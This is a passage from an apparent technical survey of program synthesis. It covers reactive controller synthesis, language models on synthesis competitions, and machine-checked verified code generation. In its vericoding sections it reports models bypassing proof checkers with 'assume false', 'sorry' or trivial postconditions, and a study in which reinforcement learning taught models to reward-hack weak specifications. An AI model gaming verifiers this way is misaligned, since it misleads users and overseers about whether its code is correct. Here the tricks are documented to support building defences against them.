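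| 171 protocols | 140 (70.9 s) | 136 (102.2 s) | 102 (35.0 s) |
| 42 recursive functions | 41 (39.1 s) | 41 (48.3 s) | 39 (9.0 s) |

GPT-5 solved about as many tasks as the dedicated tools, and slightly more of the SyGuS problems. The SyGuS result is impressive because those problems came from cvc5's own test collection, but the collection is public and some of it may have been in GPT-5's training data. On the fourth group, LTL controllers, the dedicated tool did clearly better.

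The times are harder to compare. Qwen's low average time on the protocols leaves out 69 tasks on which it ran for the full ten minutes without success. With failures included, Qwen took about 45,000 seconds in total and PolySemist about 28,500. The dedicated tools also ran on ordinary processors, while Qwen used a high-end graphics processor.

The models received no counterexamples. GPT-5 had one attempt at each task, and Qwen received the same prompt repeatedly until a program passed or time ran out. The experiment therefore tested how well the models could guess programs, not how well they would work inside a CEGIS loop. Without feedback, Qwen often repeated its mistakes. On one recursive function, it made 516 proposals, only two of them distinct. An enumerative tool can avoid repetition entirely. Feedback would probably have helped, and both models were well behind the best available by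 late 2026, so these results likely understate what current models can do.

Passing the check also meant something different in each group. An SMT solver proved the SyGuS solutions correct for all inputs. A model checker examined the protocols only at fixed settings, such as a set number of computers, so a protocol that passed with three computers might still fail with four. For the recursive functions, the checker only searched for counterexamples. Earlier work had proved Cataclyst's solutions to these tasks correct, but those proofs don't cover any different programs the models wrote.

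The models and the dedicated tools often solved different tasks. Between them, the three systems solved 147 of the 148 SyGuS problems and 157 of the 171 protocols. Egolf and colleagues therefore suggest running both kinds of tool in parallel. This adds no risk of accepting a wrong program, because every result must pass the same checker.

Hybrid tools combine language models and symbolic search more closely. In 2024, Li, Parsert and Polgreen built one that calls a language model during an enumerative search and uses probabilities to decide which expressions to try first. Egolf and colleagues report that it solved more problems than either cvc5 or GPT-3.5 alone. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) combines a language model with symbolic search, guided by a verifier, for problems in first-order logic.

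### Choosing a method

The best method depends mainly on what the user can provide:

- A complete formula for a short function on integers or bits: try a SyGuS solver first. It often finishes within seconds and can prove the result for all inputs.
- A complete formula and axioms for a more abstract subject, such as algebra: use a deductive prover. Vampire solved problems about groups that the standard SyGuS format can't express.
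- A known algorithm with uncertain details: write a sketch, and find out which inputs the checker covers. If the check is bounded, verify the finished program separately.
- Only examples: use a restricted language with version spaces, and ask for more examples where the remaining programs disagree.
- A formula for a program too long to enumerate: have a language model propose candidates, verify each one and return the counterexamples to the model.

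When a search finds no program, the next step depends on whether it exhausted the grammar or ran out of time. If it exhausted the grammar, the user should extend the grammar or check whether the specification can be met at all. If it ran out of time, a sketch or a smaller grammar may help, because a correct program may be among the candidates it didn't reach.

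## Synthesising a controller that must answer every input

A function such as the maximum can handle each input separately, but a controller's output can affect what it faces later, and one that looks harmless now may leave it with no correct output later. Reactive synthesis, the construction of controllers from temporal specifications, therefore treats the problem as a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the controller chooses the outputs, and the controller wins if the resulting run meets the specification. A specification is realisable exactly when the controller has a strategy that wins every run.

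### A tank that runs dry

Suppose a controller runs a water tank's pump and must keep the level between marks 1 and 4 on a gauge. At each step, users draw 0, 1 or 2 units, and then the pump adds 0 or 1. The controller receives the amount drawn as input before it sets the pump. The specification is G (1 ≤ level ≤ 4), where level is the reading at the end of each step.

The algorithm for solving this game starts with the four permitted levels and removes every level from which some draw leaves the pump unable to reach a level still in the set. It repeats this step until the set stops changing. The controller can stay safe forever from exactly the levels that remain.

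| Round | Levels still in the set | Removed | Highest level the pump can reach after a draw of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | {2, 3, 4} | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | {3, 4} | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | {4} | 4 | 3 |

No level remains, so the specification is unrealisable. The table also contains the environment's winning plan, which is to draw 2 units at every step. Even if the tank starts full, its level then leaves the permitted range after four steps.

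With a pump that can add 0, 1 or 2 units, the first round removes nothing, because the controller can add exactly what the users have just drawn and keep the level the same from one step to the next. This model leaves out changes within a step, when the level may dip below mark 1 before the pump responds.

Many other controllers would also work. There are 12 combinations of level and draw. At level 4 with no draw, the pump must stay off, and at level 1 with a draw of 2, it must add 2. Other combinations allow more than one response. Choosing one allowed response for each combination gives 11,664 different correct controllers. The controller that always adds the amount drawn doesn't need to read the gauge, but a synthesis tool that ignores controller size could return a far more complicated one.

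The order of moves can also matter. If the permitted range were only levels 1 and 2, a pump that matched the draw would still work. A pump that had to act before the draw would fail, because draws of 0 and 2 lead to levels two units apart. Engineers call a controller whose output can depend on the current input a Mealy machine, and one that must choose its output before seeing that input a Moore machine.

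### From a formula to a circuit

In the tank game, the controller needs only the current level and draw. Most temporal formulas also depend on earlier events, which an automaton tracks. Suppose the designer keeps the weaker pump but assumes that users draw nothing in the step after a draw of 2. Level 1 is then safe only if the last draw was 2, because the next must be 0. A two-state automaton records whether the last draw was 2. The game now has eight positions, each combining a level with an automaton state. The removal procedure deletes only the position with level 1 and a last draw other than 2, and the controller wins from the other seven.

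Liveness properties need a different winning condition. For G (r → F g), Finkbeiner gives an automaton with two states, which we can call "clear" and "waiting". A request without a grant moves the automaton from "clear" to "waiting", and a grant moves it back. The automaton accepts a run if it visits "clear" infinitely often. More complicated formulas need a parity condition, which gives each state a number and accepts a run if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In the two-state automaton, "clear" has the number 0 and "waiting" has 1. If the controller leaves a request unanswered forever, only 1 keeps occurring, so the automaton rejects the run.

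The classical method has five steps:

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton.
2. Turn the automaton into a game by splitting each transition into the environment's choice of inputs and the controller's choice of outputs.
3. Find the positions from which the controller can win. Safety games need only the removal procedure, while parity games need a nested version of it.
4. Choose a winning output for each position and input, which gives a finite-state machine. In a parity game, a winning player needs to know only the current position, so the machine needs no memory beyond the automaton's state.
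5. Store the machine's state in memory cells and translate its behaviour into logic gates or program code.

Current tools combine some of these steps. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) describes a tool that builds the automaton piece by piece and stops once the part built so far is enough to decide the winner. Each automaton state is labelled with formulas describing what the run still has to satisfy. A machine-learning model uses these labels to predict which choices are likely to win and should be explored first. A poor prediction wastes time, but it shouldn't produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to find a winning strategy.

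SemML also delays choosing among correct outputs. A solved game usually allows several responses in many positions, as with the 11,664 tank controllers. Delaying the choice makes it easier to merge states, because two states can share a response if their sets of allowed responses overlap. The tool then tries several ways of encoding the states as bits and returns the smallest circuit it finds. For an unrealisable specification, it can instead return the environment's winning strategy as a machine.

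### Why full LTL costs so much

Most of the computation comes from the second exponential described earlier, because a deterministic automaton has to track every possible guess at once. Starting from m states, the standard construction can produce about m^m states, ignoring constants in the exponent. For m = 16, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states.

Some specifications require enormous controllers. Suppose the environment sends any number of n-bit codes followed by a query, and the controller must report whether the query matches an earlier code. A formula of length roughly n² can express this by comparing the codes bit by bit. The controller must record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes it has seen, so it needs a different state for each set of codes. For five-bit codes there are 2³² such sets, or more than four billion.

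A circuit can store the same information in 32 memory cells, one for each code, so counting states greatly overstates the hardware needed. Symbolic tools exploit this by representing large sets of positions with compact formulas or diagrams instead of listing them. According to Finkbeiner, these tools usually perform much better than tools that list every position, especially when there are many inputs, but this isn't guaranteed.

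### Restricting the formula

GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL that avoids the expensive translation. Bloem and colleagues give its winning condition as:

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F pₘ) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F qₙ)

Each p and q is a statement about the current values of the signals. If the environment makes every p true infinitely often, the controller must make every q true infinitely often. The designer can add conditions on the first step and rules relating each step to the next, which determine the permitted moves. The positions of the game are the possible combinations of signal values. The game is equivalent to a parity game with only three numbers, which explains the quadratic running time mentioned earlier.

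The price is a less expressive language. Even G (r → F g), the arbiter's basic requirement, doesn't fit the form directly. Finkbeiner's workaround adds a signal h that records whether a request is outstanding:

- h is off at the start.
- G (X h ↔ ((r ∨ h) ∧ ¬g)), so h is on at the next step exactly when there is an outstanding request and no grant.
- G F ¬h, so no request stays outstanding forever.

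Each added signal doubles the number of positions in the game. With a request, a grant and an h for each client, a two-client arbiter has six signals and 64 positions, while a 16-client arbiter has 48 signals and about 280 trillion positions. The running time is polynomial in the size of this game, which grows exponentially with the number of signals. The implication also allows the controller to win by making an assumption fail, which is rarely what the designer intended.

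GR(1) is nonetheless widely used. Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010) say in *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* that GR(1) covers the vast majority of properties in circuit specifications.

### Restricting the controller

Bounded synthesis accepts all of LTL but limits the number of states in the controller. *Reactive Synthesis* explains that the tool treats the transitions and outputs of a controller with k states as unknowns and finds them with a SAT solver, which is simpler than an SMT solver because it handles only true-or-false values. If there is no solution for k states, the tool tries k + 1.

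The solver also has to ensure that the controller is correct. As in model checking, the tool translates the negation of the specification into a nondeterministic automaton, which avoids the second exponential. The controller violates the specification if a run of this automaton passes through certain marked states infinitely often. To rule this out, the solver must assign a number to every reachable pair of controller state and automaton state, so that the numbers never fall along a run and rise at each marked state. No loop can then contain a marked state, because returning to the same pair would require a higher number than the one it was assigned. Every run therefore passes through marked states only finitely often, and the controller is correct.

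For the three-line arbiter specification, the search fails at k = 1. A machine with one state always responds to the same requests in the same way, so if both clients request at every step, one of them never receives a grant. At k = 2, the alternating arbiter is a solution.

Bounded synthesis is slow when no controller exists. A failed search at ten states doesn't rule out a controller with eleven, and the limit at which the search could stop is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. A tool can avoid some of this work by also searching for a small winning strategy for the environment at the same time. The smallest controller may also be hard to understand, because even a machine with few states can contain many loops. *Reactive Synthesis* therefore describes an extension that limits the number of loops as well as the number of states.

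### The AMBA bus arbiter

The best-known case study for these methods is the arbiter of the AMBA AHB, a bus that connects components on a chip. Up to 16 components, called masters, can request the bus, and some transfers lock it for several steps. In 2007 Bloem and colleagues wrote a GR(1) specification with four assumptions and eleven guarantees, and synthesised an arbiter from it.

The resulting circuit was correct, but Finkbeiner and Jacobs report in *Lazy Synthesis* that it was about 100 times larger than the manually written code. It also grew exponentially with the number of masters, while the manual version hardly grew.

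Godhal and colleagues used the same synthesis tool but rewrote the specification. Their results for the arbiter were:

| Masters | Gates, earlier specification | Gates, rewritten | Time, earlier specification | Time, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 982 | 182 | 2 s | 1 s |
| 5 | 9,033 | 920 | 200 s | 53 s |
| 10 | 45,912 | 2,825 | 5.2 hours | 10.5 minutes |
| 16 | none | 6,056 | none | 1 hour |

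With the earlier specification, synthesis failed beyond ten masters. The new specification was longer, with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. It used a transfer-type signal that the earlier version had ignored, which made two auxiliary signals unnecessary. The extra assumptions probably helped by ruling out input sequences that the circuit would otherwise have had to handle. They also mean that the two arbiters solve slightly different problems, since the smaller one relies on the masters and other devices to follow more rules.

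The circuits' size still depended on quirks of the synthesis method. The arbiter for 12 masters had 5,178 gates but the one for 13 had only 3,712, even though adding a master should not make the circuit smaller.

The rewritten specification cut the ten-master circuit by a factor of 16. If the hundredfold difference between the original circuit and the manual version holds at that size, the new circuit is still about six times larger than the manual one. This is a rough guess because Godhal and colleagues give no manual gate count for the arbiter. They also synthesised two other parts of the bus, with 157 and 214 gates, and describe both as very small even compared with manual designs.

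Finkbeiner and Jacobs reduced the problem differently. The standard already determines much of the arbiter's behaviour, so they modelled that part by hand and synthesised only the decisions about which master to serve. A loop much like CEGIS then searched for a small controller. For typical fairness requirements, the number of states in the synthesised part grew linearly with the number of masters, which is a big improvement on exponential growth, although a person had designed the rest.

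### Language models on the competition problems

Researchers compare synthesis tools in SYNTCOMP, an annual competition that ranks tools both by the number of problems they solve and by the size of their solutions (Sakr, Sickert and colleagues, 2024). In 2025, ltlsynt won by solving 1,297 of the 1,586 LTL problems, ahead of an earlier version of SemML, which solved 1,295.

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on these problems and reached opposite conclusions. In March, Egolf and colleagues found that ltlsynt was far ahead of GPT-5. In May, *Natural Synthesis* reported that GPT-5.5 had overtaken it. Their methods differed in several ways:

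| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 433 labelled as realisable | all 1,586, including unrealisable ones |
| Model | GPT-5, medium reasoning | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting |
| Output | SMV, a model checker's input language | Verilog, a hardware design language |
| Attempts | one | one, plus two repairs using counterexamples |
| Time limit for the model | 10 minutes, including the check | 10 minutes for each check |
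| Time limit for ltlsynt | 10 minutes | 60 minutes, in the competition |
| Solved by the model | 229 (53%) | 1,467 (92%) |
| Solved by ltlsynt | 396 (91%) | 1,297 (82%) |

The results table in *Natural Synthesis* lists the March result as 229 out of 1,586, but Egolf and colleagues tried only 433 problems.

Counterexamples account for a small part of the change. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems on its first attempt, 95 more than ltlsynt, and the two repair rounds added 75. The repair rounds helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, raising its total from 1,193 to 1,355. Without them, it would have finished behind ltlsynt.

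In March, requiring GPT-5 to write AIGER, a bare list of gates and memory cells, cut the number of problems it solved from 229 to 150 and raised its syntax errors from 51 to 145. SMV and Verilog let a model use named variables and ordinary expressions. Neither study tested the same model in both SMV and Verilog, so the effect of switching to Verilog is unknown.

GPT-5.5 needed to reason before answering to do well. It solved 123 problems with reasoning switched off, 911 at the low setting and 1,287 at medium. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the May result, because GPT-5.5 used an average of about 6,900 reasoning tokens per problem at its highest setting, while GPT-5 had produced about 8,900 tokens of output per problem in March. The newer model seems to have been better at these problems, although the two sets of problems were different and a limit of 16,384 tokens cut GPT-5 off before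 it answered 72 problems in March.

*Natural Synthesis* includes unrealisable specifications, for which the model has to write the environment's winning strategy. Leaving them out would have excluded more than half of the problems that GPT-5.5 solved on its first attempt (752 of 1,392).

The models had their clearest advantage on problems with many clients. On 57 designs, each with the largest number of clients used in the competition, ltlsynt and SemML solved 19 each and GPT-5.5 solved an average of 41. One of these designs is the completion detector mentioned earlier, which signals when all its clients have reported. With 27 clients, a tool that uses a separate state for each possible set of clients that have reported needs about 134 million states. The Verilog solution stores one bit per client and checks whether all the bits are on, so the code is as short for 27 clients as for three.

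The competition total may overstate the models' general ability, because many problems are versions of the same design. The detector alone appears with ten different numbers of clients. The problems are also public, so the models may have seen related solutions in training, although the researchers removed names and comments from the specifications.

The comparison also used the 2025 results for the dedicated tools. Křetínský and colleagues report that SemML 2.0, released in April 2026, solves significantly more of the 2025 problems than ltlsynt and SemML's previous version. *Natural Synthesis* didn't test SemML 2.0, so GPT-5.5's lead over the best dedicated tool may be smaller than reported.

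### Correct by construction or by checking

A controller from ltlsynt is correct by construction, provided the tool has no bugs. Each step from formula to circuit preserves the specification, so the result needs no separate check. Verilog from a language model has no such guarantee, and the only evidence that it meets the specification comes from model checking it afterwards.

This difference affects the scores. In March, Egolf and colleagues also ran a model checker on the 396 circuits from ltlsynt. It confirmed 354 and ran out of time on the other 42, which they still counted as solved. The check also ran out of time on 41 of GPT-5's candidates, which counted as failures because nothing else showed that they were correct. If only confirmed results counted, ltlsynt would lead by 354 to 229. Checking also limited the models' scores in May, so *Natural Synthesis* describes its totals as a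 lower bound.

A machine that gets stuck can trivially satisfy any LTL formula, because LTL describes infinite runs and the machine has none. SMV allows such machines, so besides checking the formula, Egolf and colleagues checked that every state had a next step for every input. They also confirmed that the machines were deterministic, in four cases by hand.

Makers of dedicated synthesis tools don't rely on correctness by construction alone. Křetínský and colleagues wrote their own model checker to test SemML's output, since a correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. An engineer with enough computing time can model-check any synthesised controller. But for the largest circuits, where the check doesn't finish, the only assurance comes from using a tool that is correct by construction.

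### Designs for any number of clients

Hardware designers would often prefer one design that works for any number of clients. *Natural Synthesis* asked both models for such designs, using 57 specifications that leave the number of clients open. Counterexamples raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average from 35.0 to 38.3 passing designs but didn't improve GPT-5.5's average of 35.7.

"Passed" has a weaker meaning here, because the researchers ran the model checker separately for each number of clients they chose, up to 27, the largest in the competition. As with the protocols in the previous section, a pass at these sizes proves nothing about larger ones. For example, a detector could use a five-bit counter to count the clients that have reported. It would work for up to 31 clients and so pass every check. With 32, the counter would overflow before it reached the total, and the detector would never signal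 completion.

Testing more sizes wouldn't show that a design works for every number of clients, because that question is undecidable in general. Synthesis is also undecidable for a fixed number of separate controllers, even two, if each receives inputs the other can't work out.

Despite these results, one can still prove that a particular design is correct for every size, for instance by induction on the number of clients. Restricting the layout can also help. For the AMBA bus, researchers have synthesised a component that serves a single master and can be connected in a ring with any number of copies of itself. It has 14 states and took about an hour to synthesise.

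## Generating code together with a machine-checked proof

Induction can prove a program correct however many times its loops run, just as it can prove a hardware design correct for any number of clients. Language models can now write such proofs along with the code, usually for the tools Dafny, Verus or Lean.

### How the checkers work

Dafny is a programming language in which functions have contracts. Its verifier translates a program and its contract into an intermediate language called Boogie, derives the formulas that must hold for the program to meet the contract, and passes them to an SMT solver called Z3 (Erfan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *From Natural Language to Verified Code*). Verus also relies on an SMT solver but checks programs written in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software.

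In Lean, a proof assistant, the user writes a theorem stating that the program returns a correct result for every permitted input, then builds the proof from commands called tactics, such as "use induction" or "split into cases". A small program called the kernel checks every step. Dafny and Verus leave more of the steps to the solver, so their users usually write less, but a Lean proof can be rechecked without trusting a solver.

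Take the maximum again, this time of a list a whose elements are numbered from 0. The precondition is that the list isn't empty. The postcondition has two parts: the result m is at least as large as every element, and m is itself an element. This program meets it:

```
m := a[0]
i := 1
while i < length(a):
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return m
```

The verifier can't run the loop on every possible list, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and again after each pass. Three are enough here:

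- 1 ≤ i ≤ length(a)
- m is at least as large as each of the first i elements
- m is one of the first i elements

That leaves four things to prove:

1. The invariants hold at the start. At that point i is 1 and m is a[0], which exists because the list isn't empty.
2. Each pass preserves them. If a[i] is larger than m, it becomes the new m and is larger than all the elements before it. Otherwise m is already at least as large as a[i].
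3. They imply the postcondition at the end. The loop stops when i is no longer less than length(a), and the first invariant then gives i = length(a). The "first i elements" are now the whole list.
4. The loop ends. The number length(a) − i falls by one on each pass and can't drop below zero.

Invariants can be true but too weak to prove a program correct. If the programmer leaves out the third invariant, the other two allow m to be 9 when i is 2 for the list 5, 3, 7. No real run reaches that state, but a run that continued from it would return 9, which isn't in the list. The verifier therefore rejects a correct program because an invariant is missing.

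### Writing, checking and repairing

Models seldom supply every hint on the first attempt, so most systems run in a loop. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) give the model a file with a specification and gaps for the code and proof. A script scans the model's answer for ways of bypassing the checker, and then the checker runs on the completed file. If either step fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to five times on most tasks.

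The scan is necessary because all three languages let a user leave a proof unfinished. In Dafny, the line "assume false" makes everything after it provable, since anything follows from a contradiction. In Lean, "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. A model could also replace the postcondition with "true". The repair system in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) compares the contract with the original and rejects known bypasses. A second model then looks for subtler tricks, such as redefining a term in the contract so that it is always true.

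Error messages help, but they need interpreting. If the third invariant is missing from the maximum program, Dafny can report that it couldn't prove the postcondition. A wrong program can produce the same message, and the solver may run out of time on a true statement. The model has to decide whether to change the code, add a hint or break the proof into smaller pieces.

### Scores from September 2025 to June 2026

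Bursuc and colleagues coined "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. In their September 2025 results, 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean were solved by at least one of nine models. The best individual models solved fewer, with Claude Opus 4.1 reaching 67.5% in Dafny and GPT-5 reaching 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. In a sample of successful solutions that the researchers inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones.

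The three languages also had different sets of tasks. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, therefore wrote matching contracts in all three for 77 textbook algorithms, such as operations on balanced trees and shortest paths in graphs. In this benchmark, from February 2026, two of the models solved the following shares:

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 repair rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
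| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 repair rounds | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The figures exclude verified programs that a language model judged to be cheating or using a simpler algorithm than the task named. Without this filter, Gemini's Dafny score would be 55.8% and GPT-5.3 Codex's Lean score would be 23.4%. Some of the excluded programs were correct, since bubble sort meets a sorting specification even if the task named merge sort.

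Dafny still led on matched tasks, so easier problems can't fully explain its lead. Dafny's integers have no size limit and it manages memory automatically, whereas a Verus proof must rule out overflow and the code must follow Rust's strict memory rules. Gemini's Verus attempts still contained many syntax and type errors after 15 rounds, and its Lean attempts often cited lemmas that don't exist. The matching may have put Lean at a disadvantage, though, because the shared contracts aren't always written in a style that suits Lean.

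Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, measured the stages separately on 1,006 programming-contest problems in Rust with Verus. In this benchmark, first published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of ten models in each of these tasks, with one attempt per problem:

| What the model received | What it had to write | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| English description | Code | 97.5% |
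| English description | Specification | 57.2% |
| Correct specification and code | Proof | 13.8% |
| English description | All three | 6.8% |

Some later papers quote 5.3% for the last row, which comes from an earlier version of the benchmark. If the three stages succeeded independently, all three would succeed on about 7.7% of problems, which is close to the measured 6.8%.

### Why a missing hint is easier than the whole task

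In June 2026, Breen and colleagues tested their repair system, AxDafny, on two kinds of task. The first used DafnyBench, a set of 782 verified programs with the invariants and other hints removed, where the model has to restore enough hints for Dafny to accept each program again. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, AxDafny succeeded on 725 programs (92.7%), compared with 68.5% for a single attempt by the same model. The second used 250 contest problems that came with a specification but no code. AxDafny succeeded on 56.4% of these, and on only 28% of the hard ones.

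A DafnyBench program has already passed the verifier once, so the model starts with matching code and contract in a form that Dafny can handle, and the missing hints may be only a few lines. VeriContest's proof task also supplies the code and the contract, but the model must write the entire proof, and the reference proofs have a median of 94 lines for 33 lines of code. The gap between 92.7% and 13.8% still overstates the difference in difficulty, because AxDafny had many attempts and worked in Dafny. On a 200-problem subset of VeriContest, ten rounds of repair raised GPT-5.5's success rate to 48.5%, while ten independent attempts reached only 20.5%, so the error messages helped much more than fresh starts.

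A system that writes the code as well as the proof must also choose an algorithm, and that choice affects the proof. AxDafny often found programs that were easy to verify but slow. Of its 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, only 38 passed the original contest tests. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. The contracts didn't limit running time, and Dafny's translation to Python made the programs even slower.

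Repair doesn't help in the same way when the specification is incomplete. If a model drops the requirement that the maximum be an element of the list, the proof needs one fewer invariant and the checker reports no error.

### The newest models

By October 2026, writing proofs was no longer the bottleneck on VeriContest. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the benchmark's programs and specifications into Lean and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the proofs. The model proved all 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. It could submit each proof up to 40 times, but 71% passed on the first submission and none needed more than seven.

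One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The program removes the last digit of the remaining number and appends it to the result, so for 123 the pair (remaining, result) goes through these states:

(123, 0) → (12, 3) → (1, 32) → (0, 321)

The specification defines the answer with a recursive function that does the same to numbers of unlimited size and returns 0 if the result won't fit in 32 bits. Opus 5.5's main invariant was that this function, started from the current pair, gives the expected final answer. This holds for every state above, and in the last one the answer is the result. The whole proof took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean. The benchmark's own Verus proof uses essentially the same invariant, but the model hadn't been given it.

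The 71% can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 13.8%, because Opus 5.5 could test drafts in Lean before submitting them and consult other accepted proofs. A second experiment allows a closer comparison, because Opus 5.5 received only the Verus specification and code, with up to ten iterations. It succeeded on 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, including 18 at the first attempt. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so it may have seen some of them in training. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the main experiment, but remembering a Verus invariant could have helped there too.

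Cheaper models were nearly as capable. On a sample of ten theorems, GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at about $0.40 per theorem, and Claude Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none.

These proofs all started from specifications that people had reviewed. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) began with published descriptions of algorithms, mostly for graphs. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 drafted the pseudocode and contract, which a person reviewed and locked. The lock also covered every definition the contract used, because weakening a definition weakens the contract without changing its text. The models then wrote the code and the proof, with occasional human advice.

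Before attempting a proof, the models tested their invariants on random inputs. A tool took states from real runs, changed them while keeping the invariants true, and continued the run to see whether anything went wrong. This finds weaknesses such as the state with m = 9 in the maximum example.

By November 2026 the team had verified 37 algorithms in 74,539 lines of Dafny. The largest, at 9,731 lines, was the Hopcroft–Tarjan test of whether a graph stays connected after the removal of any two vertices. It took 14 days, and the team knows of no earlier machine-checked proof of the algorithm. Many of the others took a day, but the slowest took 123 days, including long periods when work had stalled. Wesselink and colleagues found that the solver often caused more trouble than the mathematics. In one algorithm, 36 parts of the proof timed out until the models hid most of the definitions from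 the solver and stated the necessary facts in separate lemmas. The algorithms are well known, so the results don't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar ones.

### Verified but vacuous

A high acceptance rate means little if the contracts are empty. In November 2026, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, proposed asking three separate questions about verified code:

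- Did the verifier accept it?
- Does a postcondition refer to the separate file that defines the specification?
- Does the specification capture what the user wanted?

They first rebuilt a pipeline that Li and colleagues had published in 2025, using Claude Opus 4.7. The model writes Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler turns it into Python. They ran it ten times per problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and on two harder collections:

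| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | about 11% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

For nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs, Dafny had proved only basic properties, such as termination, and nothing general about whether the answer was right. The likely cause is that the example in the prompt has no postcondition. It lists expected outputs instead, which Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks only when the program runs. The code was mostly good, with 92.6% of all samples passing HumanEval's standard tests, but the proofs contributed little to that result.

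Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference to the specification file doesn't by itself show that a proof is empty. A postcondition such as "the result equals 2x" may say everything necessary without mentioning the file, while one that refers to a named condition may be empty because that condition is always true. This caution applies to the 3.4% of accepted HumanEval programs that had a postcondition but no reference, but not to the programs with no postcondition, for which Dafny had no statement about the result to prove. The researchers accept that the original pipeline worked as designed, but object to summarising it with the acceptance rate.

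They illustrate a weak specification with a function that should return the maximum of a list. Its postcondition refers to a condition called MaxCorrect, so it passes the reference check. But MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0, so Dafny will accept a function that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7. Either half of the postcondition in the earlier example would have ruled this out, since 0 is smaller than 7 and isn't in the list.

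Their own pipeline rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. Even so, some fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests:

| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

Weak specifications are a likely cause of these failures, but the study doesn't establish why each program failed. The translation to Rust or the tests could be wrong, or a program could be too slow, as AxDafny's was. The specifications were also checked directly. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also had a specification that passed VeriContest's checks. The other 781 programs were probably correct, but their proofs were about specifications that the benchmark rejected.

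Training a model against a verifier can teach it to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open models whenever Dafny accepted their programs. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to satisfy weak specifications without implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models use the verifier's feedback over several turns, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. A gap in the specification can therefore lead to reward hacking even when the proof checker has no flaw.

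### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

For decades, proofs took too much work for verification to be used in ordinary software. The standard example is seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, and that the proof took 20 person-years, or half a person-day per line of code. Erfan and colleagues put the effort at eleven person-years, which is still about two hours a line. Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would.

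In December 2025 he predicted that language models would make proofs cheap enough for verification to become mainstream. He reasons that a wrong proof does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. People could then stop reading generated code, just as they no longer read the machine code compilers produce.

Small programs with machine-checked proofs have already become much cheaper to produce. VeriContest's programs average about 37 lines, so the $1,792 that Serbanuta and colleagues spent on Opus 5.5 comes to roughly five cents per line of code. This isn't a fair comparison with seL4, because seL4's parts depend on each other, while contest problems are short and separate. There is less evidence on larger systems. In May 2026, Tan reported weak preliminary results on tasks from a real Rust cryptography library, using models that are now old. Serbanuta and colleagues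 say they don't yet know how far their results apply to customers' code, where someone has to write the specifications from scratch.

Kleppmann accepts that the difficulty will move to the specification, but he expects writing one to be "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand". That comparison matters less once nobody writes proofs by hand. Writing the specification then becomes the main remaining work, and it can take a long time. Tan cites a project in which expert mathematicians spent a month translating the statement of a single theorem into Lean, before any work on the proof. Experts also make mistakes. When Xie and colleagues ran wrong outputs against VeriContest's draft specifications, they found 60 incomplete postconditions. One, for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted −9 and −8 as positions.

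The median specification in VeriContest is 26 lines long and the median program is 33, so reading the specification instead of the code saves little work. It saves much more for the Hopcroft–Tarjan test, as it does for the aircraft controller. The test's contract concerns only whether removing vertices disconnects the graph, so a reviewer can judge it without understanding the search trees and bookkeeping that make the algorithm fast, or any of the 370 lemmas in the proof.

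## Controllers that meet their specification and still behave badly

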